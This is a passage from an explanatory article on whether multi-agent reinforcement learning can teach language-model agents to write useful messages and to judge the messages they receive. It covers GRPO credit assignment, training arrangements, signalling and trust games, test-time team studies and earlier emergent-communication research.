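# Can multi-agent reinforcement learning teach AI agents to message each other and to judge the messages they receive?

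## What it means to train agents to send and judge messages

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal in steps, using tools such as a search engine or a code editor. Companies and researchers increasingly run agents in groups. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI had around 10,000 agents working at once in the group that produced its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Agents in such groups pass each other findings, requests and mistakes. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Researchers want to know whether it can teach language-model agents to write useful messages and to accept or reject the ones they receive, and whether training one agent at a time would work as well.

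Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, built an experiment around a task for four agents, A, B, C and D. Each agent holds one number that the others cannot see: A has 42, B has 17, C has 88 and D has 5. The group succeeds if any agent submits all four numbers in ascending order. Every agent has one tool for sending text to one teammate or to all of them, and another for opening the messages it receives. Sorting four numbers is trivial, so nearly all the difficulty is in sharing them.

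A has to decide what to send, to whom and when. Broadcasting "42" once is enough, and broadcasting it five times clutters every agent's limited context (the text a model can take into account at once). A private note to B helps only if B submits the answer or passes the number on.

Judging messages is a different skill from sending them. Suppose D opens two messages, one from B reporting that its number is 17, and one from C, relaying an earlier exchange, reporting that B's number is 70. D cannot see B's number, so it can only choose which message to act on, and its best clue is that B knows the number first-hand. From here on, "believing" a message just means acting on its content.

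The agents also have to divide the work. If all four wait for somebody else to submit, the group fails even if every number is delivered and every message is believed. In a search task, dividing the work means searching different areas.

A group can be good at one of these skills and bad at another. In the plain version of the task, which has no garbled relays, every report is true, so accepting all of them does no harm. A high score there is evidence that the agents send messages well, but it is hardly any evidence that they can judge them.

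### Learning from attempts

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Its policy is the rule, stored in the model's weights, that gives the probability of each possible next token after everything the model has read and written so far. Reinforcement learning changes that rule by trial and error. The model attempts a problem, a program gives the attempt a score, called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the weights so that text from high-scoring attempts becomes more likely. The reward can be simple. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, checked final answers in mathematics against the known solution and ran test cases on code, with a further reward for correct formatting. This worked without anyone specifying what good reasoning looks like, and the hope is that multi-agent training can teach models to write good messages in the same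 way.

A bare reward is hard to interpret, though. A score of 1 means little on a problem the model always solves and a lot on one it nearly always fails. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, deals with this by sampling several attempts at the same problem and scoring each against the others. The resulting number is the attempt's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

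Suppose the model makes four attempts and only the first is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards spread around that mean. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), a paper on training models to reason, gives it as the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, which is about 0.43 here. The correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.43, or about +1.73, and each failed attempt has −0.25 ÷ 0.43, or about −0.58. Every token in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage. Training raises the probability of every token in the correct attempt, whether it belongs to an idle remark or the decisive step, and lowers the probability of every token in the others. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move any token's probability very far in a single update.

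If all four attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that problem, however close one attempt came. Agents that never manage to exchange their numbers therefore won't learn to do so, which is a practical reason to start training from a model that sometimes succeeds.

One variant, used in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026), only subtracts the mean, which would give advantages of +0.75 and −0.25 in the example.

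A message is text that the sender generated, so the sender's advantage applies to it as it does to the sender's other text. For the recipient, the message is only context. Jha and colleagues leave received messages out of the recipient's update because the recipient did not write them. Training acts on what the recipient writes afterwards, such as a decision to use the number or to ask for it again. Sending and judging therefore improve through different tokens, often in different agents.

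### Private views, one outcome

The standard mathematical description of the four-number scene is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) defines it. The world has a true state, which each agent may see only in part. At each step, every agent receives a private observation and picks an action based only on its own history. Together, the agents' actions determine what happens next and earn a single shared reward. A solution is a set of local policies, one for each agent, that work well together.

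For language models, Liu and colleagues treat a prompt as an observation and a complete response as an action. Jha and colleagues let each agent write, call tools and read its messages at its own pace rather than in step with the others, and no agent can see another's reasoning or tool results. Messages fit into the same framework because sending is a kind of action and receiving is a kind of observation (Amato, 2024, *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*).

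Bernstein and colleagues proved that, even with two agents, no algorithm can find the best set of policies for every such problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. Practical methods instead improve policies gradually through trial and error.

Amato describes a theoretical result showing that if messages were instant, noiseless and used no resources, every agent should share everything it observes at every step. The group would then act as one decision-maker with many sensors. Language-model agents are far from those conditions. Every message takes tokens to write and fills part of a recipient's context. If each agent broadcasts once, a group of four handles 12 deliveries and a group of sixteen handles 240, so agents have to decide what is worth sending. The result also assumes that agents accurately pass on raw observations. Language-model agents mostly send conclusions,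 which can be wrong, so recipients have to judge the messages they receive.

### Credit, and partners that change

The four attempts in the numerical example could instead come from four teams, one of which submits the right list. Under the simplest scheme, every token from every member of that team gets +1.73, including those from an agent that broadcast its number five times. In a losing team, three agents may have done everything right while the fourth stayed silent, and all four get −0.58. Working out which agent's actions or messages caused the result is called the credit assignment problem.

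Training on many problems solves part of this. Teams in which everybody sends will win more often than teams in which somebody stays silent, so on average the updates favour sending. For behaviour that is equally common in winning and losing teams, the updates cancel out. Jha and colleagues rely on this comparison between teams, and Zarov and colleagues likewise train every token in a group on one shared advantage, without estimating what any member contributed. This makes the training signal noisy. Each agent accounts for a smaller share of the outcome as the team grows, and long attempts dilute the signal further. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, cites a software-engineering set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens and received a single pass-or-fail score for all of it.

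A finer method is to estimate what would have happened without a particular message. One could rerun the episode from that point with the message deleted or altered, and credit the message with the difference in reward. This comes much closer to teaching an agent which messages are worth sending, but it requires extra runs for every message examined. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, found only two works that attach a training signal to individual messages, in a pool of 84 collected up to May 2026. Only one of the two explicitly estimates this kind of counterfactual.

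Partners that are still learning cause a different problem. Early in training, for example, D might do most of the submitting, and A might learn to send its number straight to D. If D's policy then changes so that it leaves the submitting to C, A's number no longer reaches the agent that submits, even though A is behaving exactly as before. From A's point of view, its teammates are part of the environment, so the environment has changed. Amato explains that this nonstationarity can keep simple independent learners from ever converging. If the partners stay fixed, A faces an ordinary single-agent problem, with the partners' habits as part of the environment.

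*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) describes a loop in which each update to the learner changes the situations its teammate faces, and the teammate's next update changes the situations the learner faces. Giving all the agents the same weights does not remove the loop, because every update then changes all of them at once.

It also makes progress hard to interpret. A pair may score better because the learner improved, because the partner learned to compensate for it, or because the two settled on a convention that works with no other partner. Luo and Li separate these causes by testing all four pairings of the old and new learner with the old and new partner, and then testing the learner with unfamiliar partners.

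### Four training arrangements

Much of the disagreement about whether agents "need" multi-agent training comes down to what else is present while an agent learns.

| Arrangement | Source of incoming messages | Does anything react to the learner's messages? | Whose policy changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-agent training | None | No | The one agent's |
| One learner with scripted peers | Text written or recorded in advance | No | The learner's |
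| One learner with fixed partners | Live models that are not learning | Yes | The learner's |
| Co-training | Live models that are learning too | Yes | Every agent's |

With scripted peers, the trainer knows which messages are false, chooses how many there are, and can reward the learner for reaching the right answer despite the false ones. But scripted peers don't react to what the learner sends. Its messages can't change the outcome, so rewarding the outcome can't train it to send better ones.

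Fixed partners read and answer messages, so a clear message can earn more reward than a muddled one. The learner adapts to those partners as they are. A trainer can go further by training one agent while the others stay frozen, then freezing it and training the next. Amato notes that repeatedly finding the best response in this way leads to a local optimum, though there may be a better joint arrangement that would require several agents to change together.

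Co-training permits such joint changes, but it also makes each agent's environment shift as the others learn. It does not require separate models. *Dr. MAS* (2026), a paper on stabilizing this kind of training, allows agents either to share one set of weights and differ only in their prompts or to have their own weights.

People use "multi-agent training" loosely for training with scripted peers, training with fixed partners, and training agents together. Zhang's survey covers systems that train an orchestrator, the agent that divides a task and assigns the parts, as well as systems that train whole teams. Zarov and colleagues point to Kimi K2.5, whose developers trained only the orchestrator and kept the subagents that carry out the parts fixed, citing instability and the difficulty of telling which agent deserved credit for a result.

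### Team reward, individual reward and the score to beat

Any of these arrangements can use either a team reward or an individual reward. A team reward gives every member the same score for the group's result, while an individual reward scores each agent only on its own result. In the four-number scene, an individual reward rewards A when A itself submits the correct list. A therefore has a direct reason to open messages, which improves its own chances, but no direct reason to send "42", which improves only the chances of the other three.

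A team reward fixes that problem. Liu and colleagues also argue for it on practical grounds, because individual rewards need careful design for each agent or role, and badly matched ones can make agents work against each other. The drawback is the unclear credit already described, since an idle agent gets the same score as the teammate that did the work.

"The group's result" needs a definition too. Jha and colleagues count only the best outcome, so a team succeeds if any member is right. They think a sum would make large teams worth more merely for being large, and an average would encourage every agent to solve the whole problem separately and then argue towards a consensus. Zarov and colleagues, however, use the sum across all agents.

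Whatever the reward, a communicating group has to beat the same number of agents working without contact. This baseline, called best-of-N, counts a success if any of the N agents succeeds. If each agent succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^N. When *p* is 30 per cent, this chance is 76 per cent for four agents and 94 per cent for eight. A communicating team of four that solves 70 per cent of its problems is therefore worse than the baseline, even though it does much better than a single agent.

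The formula is only a guide, because copies of one model tend to fail on the same problems, which makes the true figure lower than the formula predicts. Researchers therefore measure the baseline directly. They also have to match the budgets, or a team may win because it had more training or more text to think in. Jha and colleagues give their solo learner the same number of agent attempts per update and the same token allowance per agent. Best-of-N can also overstate how well the silent agents do, because it assumes that someone will recognize the right answer among the N attempts. Zarov and colleagues include that choice in their comparison by following eight independent attempts with a selection step.

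Best-of-N is trivial to beat on the four-number task, because an agent that receives no messages would have to guess three numbers. The useful comparison there is with groups that can communicate but were trained with a different reward or method.

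## The argument that agents must be trained together

In 2025, companies that ran agents in groups often set out the roles and the rules of cooperation in hand-written prompts. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), an essay by Anson Ho and Jean-Stanislas Denain, predicted that training would take over this job. The argument has four steps:

1. Running agents in parallel pays.
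2. Agents that work in parallel need to share findings and avoid getting in each other's way.
3. Hand-written roles and prompts for managing this will give way to learned behaviour.
4. AI companies will therefore train agents to coordinate.

Most of the evidence that parallel work helps comes from Claude Research, an Anthropic product in which a lead agent sends out subagents to search. On Anthropic's internal test, it outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2 per cent, and working in parallel cut research time on complex queries by up to 90 per cent. Splitting a task among agents also saves memory, because a model that works through five subtasks in a row still holds data from the first four when it starts the fifth.

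The 90.2 per cent figure is less impressive given that Claude Research used 3.75 times as many tokens as the single agent. The comparison therefore mixes the benefit of working together with the benefit of doing more work. Ho and Denain grant that extra tokens explain many of the gains, but argue that current models could not use so many tokens well in one context, so the work has to be split for the extra tokens to be useful.

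They also concede that price-sensitive customers may prefer a cheaper, worse answer, and that large gains come only on tasks that divide into parts with little shared context. They believe most economically relevant tasks do, but they give no count and call the share an open problem. There is reason for caution, at least for small models. *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) describes a search over ways of arranging several copies of a 7-billion-parameter model. At an equal number of model calls, the search found no arrangement worth the computation it used.

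Agents most clearly need to avoid clashes in coding, where two agents editing the same repository can undo each other's work. Programmers can work around this by giving each agent its own copy, but Ho and Denain expect the same problem in spreadsheets and design software. Even agents that cannot interfere with each other benefit from sharing which approaches look promising.

Ho and Denain expect learned behaviour to replace hand-written prompts like Claude Research's, which fixed roles such as a "citations subagent" and specified how many subagents the lead agent should launch. Their precedent is the phrase "let's think step by step", which people had to add to their questions until better training made it unnecessary. Companies will also have more computing power to spend on training, and nobody can write down in advance how to divide every task.

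They appeal to Noam Brown, who leads multi-agent research at OpenAI. In an interview with Latent Space, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Brown complained that many approaches to multi-agent research had been "very heuristic" and had not followed the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's name for a pattern in the history of AI in which general methods that use more computing power eventually beat methods built on human insight. Brown declined to describe what OpenAI was doing instead. Some older results fit his complaint. Zarov and colleagues point out that on a set of StarCraft tasks, agents that shared weights and received only a team reward matched methods with elaborate ways of assigning credit among the agents.

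Two of Brown's other remarks complicate the appeal. Brown used to think that an AI system had to model other agents explicitly, but now thinks that models come to understand other agents' motives simply by becoming larger and more capable. If so, large enough models might learn teamwork without being trained alongside other agents. Brown also warned against expecting too much from self-play, in which a model improves by playing against itself. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, such as Go, self-play converges on a strategy that no opponent can beat on average, but that guarantee doesn't extend to cooperation.

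Ho and Denain thought major announcements about models trained to coordinate might come within a year or two. That was a good forecast. In August 2026, OpenAI's *The builder’s guide to GPT‑5.6* listed native multi-agent orchestration among the features with which the company had trained the model end to end, and Zarov and colleagues have since trained whole groups on a shared reward. But companies can adopt a method without needing it. Ho and Denain's essay suggests that agents should learn, for example, how many subagents to launch and how to divide a task, but an orchestrator could learn both while its subagents stay frozen. The essay does not explain why the subagents have to be learning too, though there is a more technical argument for this.

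### A game with one bit

When agents share a team reward, a message can increase the reward only by changing what another agent does. In a simple game, for example, a sender sees a random bit and sends either 0 or 1 as a message. The receiver sees only the message and guesses the bit. Both get a reward of 1 if the guess is right and 0 otherwise.

Let *t* be the probability that the sender tells the truth, and *f* the probability that the receiver follows the message, guessing the opposite otherwise. The pair succeeds if the sender is truthful and the receiver follows, or if the sender lies and the receiver does the opposite:

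success = *t* × *f* + (1 − *t*) × (1 − *f*)

A receiver that ignores messages agrees with them half the time by chance, so *f* is 0.5. True and false messages then both earn 0.5 on average. Individual attempts still receive positive and negative advantages by chance, but these cancel out, so the sender's expected gradient, the average push that training gives its policy, is zero.

If the receiver follows messages 60 per cent of the time, the sender earns an average of 0.6 by telling the truth and 0.4 by lying. The difference of 0.2 favours telling the truth, and in general it is 2*f* − 1, where *f* is the fraction of messages the receiver follows. Similarly, if the sender tells the truth a fraction *t* of the time, the receiver gains 2*t* − 1 by following messages rather than doing the opposite, which is zero when the sender talks at random. When *f* and *t* are both 0.5, neither agent has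 a difference in reward to learn from. *Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication* (2024) makes a similar comparison for evolving populations, between a speaker's prospects with a random listener and with a competent one.

*Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) explains why this trap is often hard to escape, even though the slightest use of the channel by one agent seems to give the other a signal to learn from. Suppose the bit is 1 in 70 per cent of rounds. A receiver without messages should always guess 1, and should keep doing so until the sender is truthful more than 70 per cent of the time. If the sender improves from 50 to 60 per cent, the receiver still guesses 1, so the sender gets no reward for improving. In practice, Eccles and colleagues often saw agents fail to use the channel, which was a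 central problem for researchers who wanted small networks to invent signals from scratch.

A trainer can avoid relying on the receiver by rewarding the message itself. In the game, that would mean rewarding the sender whenever its message matches the bit. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) applies this idea to language models with a method called CoSIR, which rewards the information agents exchange. On seven unfamiliar tasks, each scored out of 100, CoSIR beat the best alternative by a total of about 20 to 25 points, or roughly three points per task. It is difficult to know which information to reward because, as Eccles and colleagues observe, much of what an agent knows doesn't help with the task.

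The formula also makes success certain in two cases: when the sender always tells the truth and the receiver always follows, and when the sender always lies and the receiver always does the opposite. Agents that learn together can end up with either solution, but a truthful sender from one pair would fail every time with a receiver from another pair that had learned to do the opposite. *NestRL* (2026), a paper on training agents to work with people, reports a real case in which agents that updated simultaneously succeeded 100 per cent of the time with their training partners but 18.75 per cent of the time with partners they had not met. Under the nested training that the paper proposes instead, success fell by between 4.9 and 27.7 percentage points with new partners.

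### How much to trust a teammate

A small change makes the game cover trust. The receiver now has its own guess about the bit, which is right 70 per cent of the time, and a source whose errors are independent of the receiver's also tells it what the bit is. The receiver has to choose only when the two disagree. It should then go with whichever is right more often, which means following the source only if the source is right more than 70 per cent of the time.

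If the receiver is trained with teammates who are right 95 per cent of the time, it earns 0.95 by following them and 0.70 by going with its hunch, so it learns always to follow. The reward gives it no reason to check who is speaking. The same receiver falls to 40 per cent when paired with a source that is right 40 per cent of the time, which is 30 points worse than if it had ignored the source. A receiver trained with bad sources learns to ignore everyone, so it stays at 70 per cent even when paired with a source that is right 95 per cent of the time.

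So how much an agent trusts messages depends on the partners it trains with. Co-training does not fix this and could make it worse, because as teammates improve together, they give each other more reason to believe every message they receive.

To learn judgement, an agent has to meet unreliable sources in training and also have some clue to which ones they are. Suppose half the sources are right 95 per cent of the time and half 40 per cent, and the receiver is right 70 per cent of the time on its own. If it cannot tell the sources apart, following them all would make it right only 67.5 per cent of the time, so it learns to ignore them all, including the good ones. If it can see something that marks out the good sources, such as a record of their past answers, it can follow those and ignore the rest, which makes it right 82.5 per cent of the time.

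### Shared language, and partners that do not learn

For language models, messages have meaning from the start. A model that reads "the bit is 1" will probably act on it before any training. If the sender tells the truth with probability 0.9 and the receiver acts on the message with probability 0.9, the pair already succeeds 82 per cent of the time, and the sender's expected reward is 0.8 higher for telling the truth than for lying. The argument from the zero gradient is therefore much weaker for language models than for small networks that start from nothing.

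Agents that share a language still have plenty to learn, though. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) tested 11 models from 7 providers on problems that each model could handle alone. When the models had to work together, they failed to ask their partners for facts they lacked and had trouble integrating the facts they did receive. Agents also need to agree on conventions that ordinary language does not settle. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), agents frequently failed to agree on an ordering that would have let them coordinate, and they justified whatever convention they had chosen as the natural one. Renaming two actions "red light" and "blue light" made GPT models more likely to reveal information.

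These are good reasons to train agents for teamwork, but the partners do not need to learn at the same time. The sender's learning signal in the bit game is 2*f* − 1, which requires a receiver that reacts to messages, though the receiver can be frozen. A frozen receiver limits the result, because if it follows messages only 60 per cent of the time, even a perfectly truthful sender succeeds only 60 per cent of the time. If the receiver can learn as well, the pair can reach 100 per cent, whether they are trained together or in turn.

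In *Compositional RL*, Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen 3.6 27B with three larger, frozen partners. They rewarded it according to the score of the whole system's answer. In one set-up, the models answered separately and then revised after reading each other's answers. The other two set-ups merged the models' answers or drew a final answer from them. Training improved the system on all eight tasks in all three set-ups, by an average of 4.0 to 5.4 points depending on the set-up. The trained model also remained helpful on data sets and with collaboration methods it had not been trained on.

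Freezing the partners also makes it simpler to assign credit. The learner's contribution to a question is the system's score minus the score its partners would get without it. The partners' score without the learner is the same for every attempt at that question, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. Rewarding the system's score therefore has the same effect as rewarding the learner's contribution, without having to run the partners alone. If the partners were learning too, their score without the learner would change during training.

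For comparison, Feng and colleagues trained the same model on the correctness of its own answers, using two standard algorithms. This usually improved the system too, in 19 of the 24 combinations with one algorithm and 21 with the other, but when it did harm, the drop could be large. On one set of multilingual questions, a solo-trained model scored 6.2 points higher working alone but lowered the system's score by 3.6 points. On olympiad problems outside the training data, the system scored 20 and 25 points lower with the two solo-trained versions than with the untrained model.

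In *MAPoRL*, Park, Han and Guo (2025) concluded from experiments with co-trained discussion that training models individually is not enough for effective collaboration. The olympiad result is consistent with that conclusion, but the partners in *Compositional RL* did not learn. Feng and colleagues did not compare their method with co-training, so their experiment cannot show how much more the system would have improved if the partners had also learned. The set-ups also fixed who read what, so the learner did not have to decide when to write or to whom.

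A learner that always trains with the same frozen partners may still adapt too closely to them. The obvious remedy is to vary the partners, as *CollabBench* (2026) did when it trained one agent to cooperate with simulated players that had different personalities and habits.

Learning to judge messages requires even less from a partner. In the trust game, the receiver's reward depends on how often the source is right, whether or not the source reads replies, learns or is even a model. Scripted peers are therefore enough for this training, although they cannot teach an agent to question a doubtful source.

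### Teams that talk without new training

All of this assumes that agents need some training for teamwork. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, a Microsoft Research study, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) tested how well existing models work together without more such training. They gave identical agents the same task and instructions and a shared directory, but no assigned roles or orchestrator. Each agent worked in its own context and wrote findings, failures and scores to shared logs. The researchers compared the result from a team of *k* agents with the best result from *k* agents working separately, with the same resources for each agent.

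Their main test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules players must discover for themselves. Newer models do well on it, and the researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 partly because it left room for improvement. Averaged over 25 games, teams of three solved 4.6 per cent, against 1.4 per cent for the best of three independent agents. Teams of five solved 8.0 per cent, against 2.2 per cent for the best of five. It took 13 independent agents to match the teams of three and 33 to match the teams of five. The study's headline claim, that *k* communicating agents perform about as well as 4*k* independent ones, is based on these results.

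The solve rates are low, and all of the five-agent teams' wins came from four games. But in one of those games, all 64 attempts by single agents failed, while teams of five won 65 per cent of the time. The teams used nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of independent agents, but this does not explain the gap, because a pool of independent agents large enough to match the teams' results would need 3.8 to 4.9 times as many tokens as the teams.

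The researchers also tried two longer optimization tasks, one of which was to pack irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. In three hours, the best of 20 teams of three Sonnet agents scored 0.945, while the best of 60 single agents scored 0.883 and the previous record was 0.894. According to the logs, one agent on the winning team proposed placing each piece where it would touch the most occupied cells, but its own program was slow and barely raised the score. A second agent rebuilt the method from the message, without reading the code, and made it fast enough to work. A third extended the method to count the walls of the box too.

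The other task was to make the smallest program that recognizes handwritten digits with at least 99.4 per cent accuracy. A team of four GPT-5.6 Sol agents got it down to 1,957 bytes in 96 hours. The best of four independent agents reached 3,160 bytes, and the best human solution was 2,461 bytes.

Park and colleagues explain the advantage with a simple model. Suppose one agent needs one hour for the first stage of a two-stage task and five for the second, while another needs four and two. Working separately, both finish after six hours. If they share each breakthrough, they finish after three, because the team needs only the faster agent at each stage. A task with a single stage offers no such saving.

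Independent agents did better when budgets were small. On ARC-AGI-3 they led until each agent had written about 400,000 tokens, and on the digit task they led for roughly the first hour. In two of the games, five agents sharing one agent's normal budget did worse than one agent with all of it. Independent agents also did slightly better on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. At least one of two separate attempts succeeded on 62.4 per cent of tasks, while teams of two succeeded on 60.7 per cent. The researchers treat that comparison as descriptive because it involved only a few trials. They attribute the result to Terminal-Bench giving agents no reliable score while they work, so a team cannot tell which partial solution to build on.

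In the tasks where teams won, agents could check a teammate's idea against a score or a cleared level, and they were prompted to switch approaches only if another was clearly better on a measured result. They therefore seldom had to take a teammate's word. The study is good evidence that existing models can write messages worth reading, but much weaker evidence that they can judge claims they cannot check.

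The prompt is long and hand-written, with eight numbered rules on claiming distinct approaches, recording evidence and resisting early agreement. Ho and Denain expect training to replace prompts like this. The study did not include a team trained to coordinate, so it does not show how much better such a team would do, or whether it would still need the prompt.

Models that received "no new training" may still have been trained for teamwork earlier. GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced the digit result, belongs to the family that OpenAI says it trained with multi-agent orchestration. According to OpenAI's technical documentation page *Multi-agent*, GPT-5.6 agents coordinate by launching subagents, messaging and waiting. The digit result is therefore weak evidence against the view that agents need team training. It is less clear whether the Claude models had such training. Opus 4.6 also took part in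 the packing test, and *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* lists its training details as undisclosed. Zhang found that public material on industrial multi-agent systems rarely reveals the scale of their training. Earlier practice with subagents might partly explain why Claude agents make good use of each other's notes. The ARC-AGI-3 and packing results still show agents gaining a great deal from messages without training for those tasks or that shared workspace, but the agents may have had some earlier training in teamwork.

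## Small networks that learned to signal, 2016 to 2024

Before language models worked in groups, researchers studied communication with small neural networks that had no language. The networks began with random weights and a channel that could carry a few arbitrary symbols, so the symbols could only gain meaning through training. The tasks were tiny by today's standards, but they let researchers examine sending and judging messages separately, which is difficult with models that can already read and write.

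### Two ways to train a message

*Learning to Communicate to Solve Riddles with Deep Distributed Recurrent Q-Networks* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) reported the first success of deep reinforcement learning at inventing a communication protocol. Three months later, the group's *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2016) compared two methods for teams that share a reward.

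Reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL) treats a message as one more action. At each step, an agent's network takes in an observation, the last message the agent received and a memory of earlier steps. It estimates how much future reward the team will collect after each possible action and each possible message. The agent usually picks the action and the message with the highest estimates, but 5 per cent of the time it picks at random to try alternatives. Training then moves the estimates for those choices closer to the reward that followed. The sender learns whether the team did well after it sent a 1 instead of a 0, but gets no information about how the receiver used the message.

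In differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), the sender learns in which direction to change its message, not just whether the team succeeded. During training, a message is a real number, such as 0.3, that goes straight from the sender's network into the receiver's. The receiver estimates the reward for its action, and its error is the gap between that estimate and the outcome. Because the two networks form one continuous calculation, the training procedure can work out whether a slightly larger or smaller number would have reduced the error. It passes the result back through the channel and uses it to adjust the sender's weights.

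After training, the agents can send only a 0 or a 1. To prepare them for this, DIAL adds random noise to each number during training and squashes the result to between 0 and 1. The noise blurs numbers in the middle of that range much more than those at the ends, so the sender learns to use the ends. A simple threshold can later turn its numbers into bits.

DIAL also avoids the zero-gradient problem of the one-bit game, because the signal it passes back depends on the receiver's observation and action and so doesn't cancel out across wins and losses. However, the trainer needs access to the inside of both networks, while RIAL needs only the messages and the reward.

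The main test came from a riddle about prisoners in separate cells who can communicate only through a light switch in another room. Each day, a warden picks one prisoner at random, possibly one who has been picked before, and takes them to that room. The prisoner can see whether the light is on, change it, and announce that everybody has now visited the room. All the prisoners are freed if the announcement is correct and killed if it is wrong.

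Foerster and colleagues used three or four agents instead of the riddle's hundred prisoners. The team received a reward of 1 for a correct announcement, −1 for a wrong one, and 0 if nobody made an announcement within six days (for three agents) or ten days (for four). Even with four agents, a single agent has 4^88,572 possible policies, a number with more than 53,000 digits.

With three agents, RIAL and DIAL both learned the best possible policy within 5,000 episodes, whether or not the agents shared weights. DIAL with shared weights learned it fastest, using a simple protocol. From the third day on, a prisoner who enters the room needs to know only whether one or two prisoners have been there before, which the switch can record with its two positions. If "off" means one and "on" means two, a newcomer who finds the light off turns it on, a newcomer who finds it on makes the announcement,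 and a returning prisoner leaves it as it is.

With four agents, DIAL with shared weights did best, while RIAL agents with separate weights did no better than agents that couldn't communicate. In another task, two agents each saw a picture of a handwritten digit. Each could send the other one bit per round for four rounds, and then had to name the digit the other had seen. The DIAL agents worked out a binary code for the ten digits, but the RIAL agents failed to learn the task.

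There is a good case for training the sender and receiver together when agents have to invent a code, and trial and error alone can fail even on small problems. These results cover only sending and decoding, because every message came from a teammate with the same reward and the receivers never needed to doubt it.

Some networks also learned when not to send a message. In *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* (2016), simulated cars at a road junction exchanged lists of numbers instead of bits. Many of their messages were close to zero, even when the sender's internal state was not, which suggests that the cars mostly communicated only when needed.

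### Messages that change nothing

Researchers often concluded that agents were communicating from a pattern in their messages, such as an agent sending symbol 3 whenever it was about to turn left. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) showed that such a pattern can appear even when the messages have no effect on any agent.

They separated two conditions for communication. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. An agent shows positive listening if a message changes its behaviour, compared with receiving no message. Most of the measures in use at the time tested only signalling. One of them, speaker consistency, compares how often a message *m* and the sender's next action *a* occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

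speaker consistency = Σ *p*(*a*, *m*) × log [*p*(*a*, *m*) ÷ (*p*(*a*) × *p*(*m*))]

The sum runs over all pairs of action and message. It is zero if the message carries no information about the action, and it can reach about 0.69 with two possible actions.

Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on games in which each agent picks an action and a table gives its reward for each combination of actions. The two agents had different tables, so their interests overlapped only in part. Both agents could see both tables, which changed every round, and each sent the other a symbol before acting. Speaker consistency was well above zero, and one agent clearly signalled its next move.

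The researchers then trained new pairs and replaced every message with a random symbol before it arrived. Speaker consistency barely changed, even though nothing an agent sent could affect its partner. For the normally trained agents, they also calculated how the receiver's choice of action would change with each possible message. In nearly all games, it hardly changed.

| Actions per agent | Speaker consistency, normal training | Speaker consistency, scrambled messages | Speaker consistency, separate networks | Games in which the message had almost no effect |
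|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 89.3% |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 97.9% |
| 8 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 99.9% |

The messages reflected the senders' actions because each agent used the same internal layers to choose both. Training shaped those layers around the action the agent was about to take, which also shaped the message. When the researchers used separate networks for actions and messages, the pattern largely disappeared. The receivers also had little to gain from the messages, because they could use the reward tables to predict the other agent's move about as well without a message.

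Lowe and colleagues didn't expect this failure to be common. They advised testing a message's effect by changing it and watching how the receiver's behaviour changes. Cutting off the channel is a worse test, because a network may fail simply because the input is unfamiliar. A rise in reward when agents gain a channel is good evidence that they use it, but it is less helpful for comparing two methods, since one team may earn more just by acting better, not by communicating better.

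Eccles and colleagues added positive signalling to the training objective, using a penalty that depends on how random the sender's choice of message is in each situation. This penalty can make messages more informative, but it does not reward the receiver for using them.

Positive listening does not measure judgement, because an agent that obeys every message, true or false, gets the highest possible score. If an agent considers a false message and rejects it, it behaves exactly like one that never read it. *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey of the field, therefore widened the term to include messages that an agent processes and then disregards. This wider definition is closer to the ordinary idea of listening, but it is harder to measure from behaviour. To detect judgement, a researcher has to vary whether messages are true and check that the receiver follows the true ones more often.

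### Senders with other interests

A sender that shares its reward with the receiver gains nothing by misleading it, but economists had long studied senders that do gain from it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analysed cheap talk, the economists' term for messages that have no direct effect on the sender's payoff, do not bind the sender and cannot be verified. The further the interests of sender and receiver diverge, the less such messages can convey. When those interests differ somewhat, the sender in effect reveals only a range that contains the truth.

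Suppose the sender knows a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the receiver has to guess it. The receiver wants the guess to be as accurate as possible, while the sender wants it to be 0.1 too high. If the receiver believed the reports were exact, the sender would add 0.1 to each one, so the receiver has no reason to believe they are exact.

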